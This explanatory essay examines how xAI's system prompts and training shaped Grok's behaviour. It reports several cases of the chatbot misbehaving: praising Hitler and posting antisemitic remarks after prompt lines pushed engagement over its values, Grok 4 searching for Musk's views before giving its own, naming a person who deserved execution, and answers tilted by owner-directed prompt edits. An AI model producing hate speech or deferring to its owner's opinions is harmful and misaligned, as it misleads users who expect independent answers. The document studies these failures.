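In the first prompts it published, xAI instructed Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", according to a Verge report copied in techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Of the major companies The Verge checked, only xAI and Anthropic had made their prompts public. By November 2025, xAI's published prompts covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X, the feature that explains posts, and the text xAI inserts before requests from outside developers, according to the Future of Life Institute.

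Publishing the prompts lets outsiders compare successive approved versions. It offers much less protection against unauthorised edits if staff copy the prompts to GitHub by hand, as they did in July 2025, because someone who skips the review is unlikely to update the public copy. More recent evidence on xAI's openness is mixed. In April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. He may have considered xAI's collection too incomplete to count, or he may not have been thinking of xAI.

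Review and publication also do not restrain the owner. In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Nobody called that change unauthorised, and from xAI's point of view it was in control of its product. But a user who thought Grok was an independent judge had as much reason to object as in February.

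### What the wording of a prompt can do

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. According to the statement that Willison reproduced, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on the instructions to find the cause. An ablation removes part of a system to see what changes. If hateful replies stop when a line is removed from the instructions and return when it is restored, that line contributed to them.

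xAI blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to go along with hate speech already in the thread. The statement gives no numbers, so it is unclear how much each line contributed and whether any of them would have done harm alone.

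Willison had first suspected two other lines, which were in the published prompt. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and the other allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users had already blamed these changes for moving Grok to the right. In one example, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Willison's guess was reasonable, but at least one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the public record, so people who relied on that record were looking at the wrong text.

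In a comment that Willison quotes, the software developer Ian Bicking objected to blaming the prompt. He argued that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have been laxer about safety in general. Musk came close to agreeing when he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The two explanations are compatible, since the prompt pushed Grok towards offensive replies and Grok's training did too little to stop it. In February, Grok's refusals had similarly been too weak to stop a demand for one full name from succeeding.

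The New York Times measured how prompts affected Grok's answers to ordinary political questions. Its reporters asked Grok 41 questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts xAI had given Grok at different times. They did this through xAI's programming interface (API), which lets developers supply their own instructions. In one example from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. It declined to answer under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt, which encouraged politically incorrect answers, it associated the left with more violent incidents.

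According to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by 11 July the updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, mainly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. If xAI wanted a general shift to the right, about a third of the answers moved in the opposite direction from the one it intended. The prompt clearly affected Grok's politics, but xAI could not control the effect very well. The May incident was a cruder example, in which one instruction about South Africa also affected answers to questions about baseball.

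### What Grok looked up

Grok 4, released in July 2025, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own, although its system prompt contained no instruction to do so. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance in its reasoning. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that several users reproduced this.

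xAI's explanation largely matched what Willison had already guessed. Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but it also knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. The wording of the question mattered here too. When users asked whom "one" should support, Grok consulted a range of sources and set out arguments on both sides.

Reviewing every edit to the prompt would not have prevented this, because no edit had caused it. Although the answers favoured xAI's owner, the company said a truth-seeking AI should not behave this way. By 15 July it had added a line to Grok's prompt requiring responses to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model. In February, too, xAI had first added a line to the prompt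 and promised something more permanent.

A related problem shows how hard such an instruction is to word. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" jokes and answered "MechaHitler". xAI told it not to search for information about its own identity, and later had to add the words "even when asked".

### What training changed

Outsiders have trouble telling when xAI has retrained Grok, because a new instruction can produce the same answers.

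In April 2025, The Decoder noticed that Grok 2 and Grok 3 both gave the same cautious answer about misinformation on X, and took this as a sign of deliberate modification. That is plausible, but an instruction or filter shared by both models would explain this more simply than retraining each of them.

Grok's answers on climate change are a similar case. In May 2025, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler found that Grok gave more room to fringe views than its earlier versions had, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. When a reporter asked about the change, Grok replied that xAI had taken steps to make it politically neutral. xAI did not comment, and a chatbot's account of its own training is not good evidence.

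The New York Times ran a better test by putting the same 41 questions to a version of Grok sold to businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions. The answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. If the tutors' work on political neutrality had moved Grok far to the right, this version should have shown it too. Most of the slant in the public chatbot in mid-2025 therefore probably came from the prompt.

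### How far xAI could steer Grok

In tests by The New York Times, changes of a few lines moved most of Grok's answers one way but some the other way. Musk had written in February 2025 that the "woke mind virus" was "tough to remove" even from Grok. If he meant that xAI could not move Grok's answers, the tests show he was wrong. Platformer drew the opposite lesson from the May incident, concluding that a chatbot ultimately expresses what its creators tell it to, whatever values its training data may contain. That conclusion doesn't account for the answers that moved the other way.

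It also leaves out Grok's continued criticism of Musk's companies. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a blog post by a company that sells AI testing tools, compared Grok 4 with three rival models. All four came out left of centre, with Grok and Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. Grok was harsher on Musk's companies than any of the others. If xAI had been trying to make Grok flatter Musk, it had made little progress with this version.

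Tests from 2026 gave conflicting results about Grok's political leaning. Fox News reported that Musk and X promoted Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" chatbot. In June, The Washington Post found that every chatbot it tested, including Grok, leaned left, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) calls the evidence on Grok mixed, since some evaluations group it with the left-leaning majority while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight.

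*PoliticsBench* (2026) gives little reason to call Grok right-wing, but good reason to place it to the right of the seven other models tested. It scored each model's answers in 20 role-play scenarios from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok averaged −7.8, while the other seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok's scores varied widely between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 30.8, so its average has a standard error of 30.8/√20, or about 7. If Grok had no lean, an average at least this far from zero would still occur about 27% of the time. The gap between Grok and the nearest other model is about 27 points, nearly four times the standard error.

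Grok's differences from other models also depend on the subject. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the study of the 2026 Swedish election, Grok was tougher on immigration and crime than the other five models. On a scale where +2 is full support, Grok scored 1.43 for immediately deporting people for minor offences and 1.40 for imprisoning children. The other models averaged 0.63 for both measures, so on average they also supported them, but less strongly.

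Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, offers a test of whether Grok favours Musk's side. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with those on Wikipedia. For nine in ten Republicans but only about half the Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. Grokipedia moved the most conservative politicians' biographies further right and the most liberal politicians' further left, so the gap between the parties no longer looks like partisan bias once one accounts for the politicians' own ideology. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money showed no extra tilt.

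The most lopsided result comes from a test that told the models not to hedge. On 21 October 2026, the research team Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, both with web search on, to recommend a candidate in each of 479 American elections, three times per election. Yam News (2026), using the team's data, reported that Grok chose a Republican 952 times and a Democrat 86 times, and declined 375 times. When GPT-6.1 Sol chose between the two parties, it picked the Democrat about 97% of the time.

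This is very different from naming Trump as the American who most deserved to die, but it doesn't measure how strongly Grok leaned. When a question has two main options, a modest preference can produce a large majority for one of them, and the demand for one name could have had the same effect in February 2025. It also doesn't show where the preference came from. Grok may have found pages that favoured Republicans, or its training may have changed. Convovo also noticed that each request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens that the team had not written and could not read or remove. These may only have described the search tool, but they could have contained instructions about politics.

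Grok's refusals varied even more than its politics. When Convovo switched off search and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok declined all three times to recommend one in 441 of the 479 elections. Grok's chat app also declined the original question. Grok 3 had named someone for execution even when the user told it not to search. Declining to recommend a candidate is a different task, so the comparison doesn't prove that xAI fixed the weakness behind the death-penalty answers. It does show that a later Grok usually declined to give a name under some conditions, though the same model gave one in about three out of four attempts with search on.
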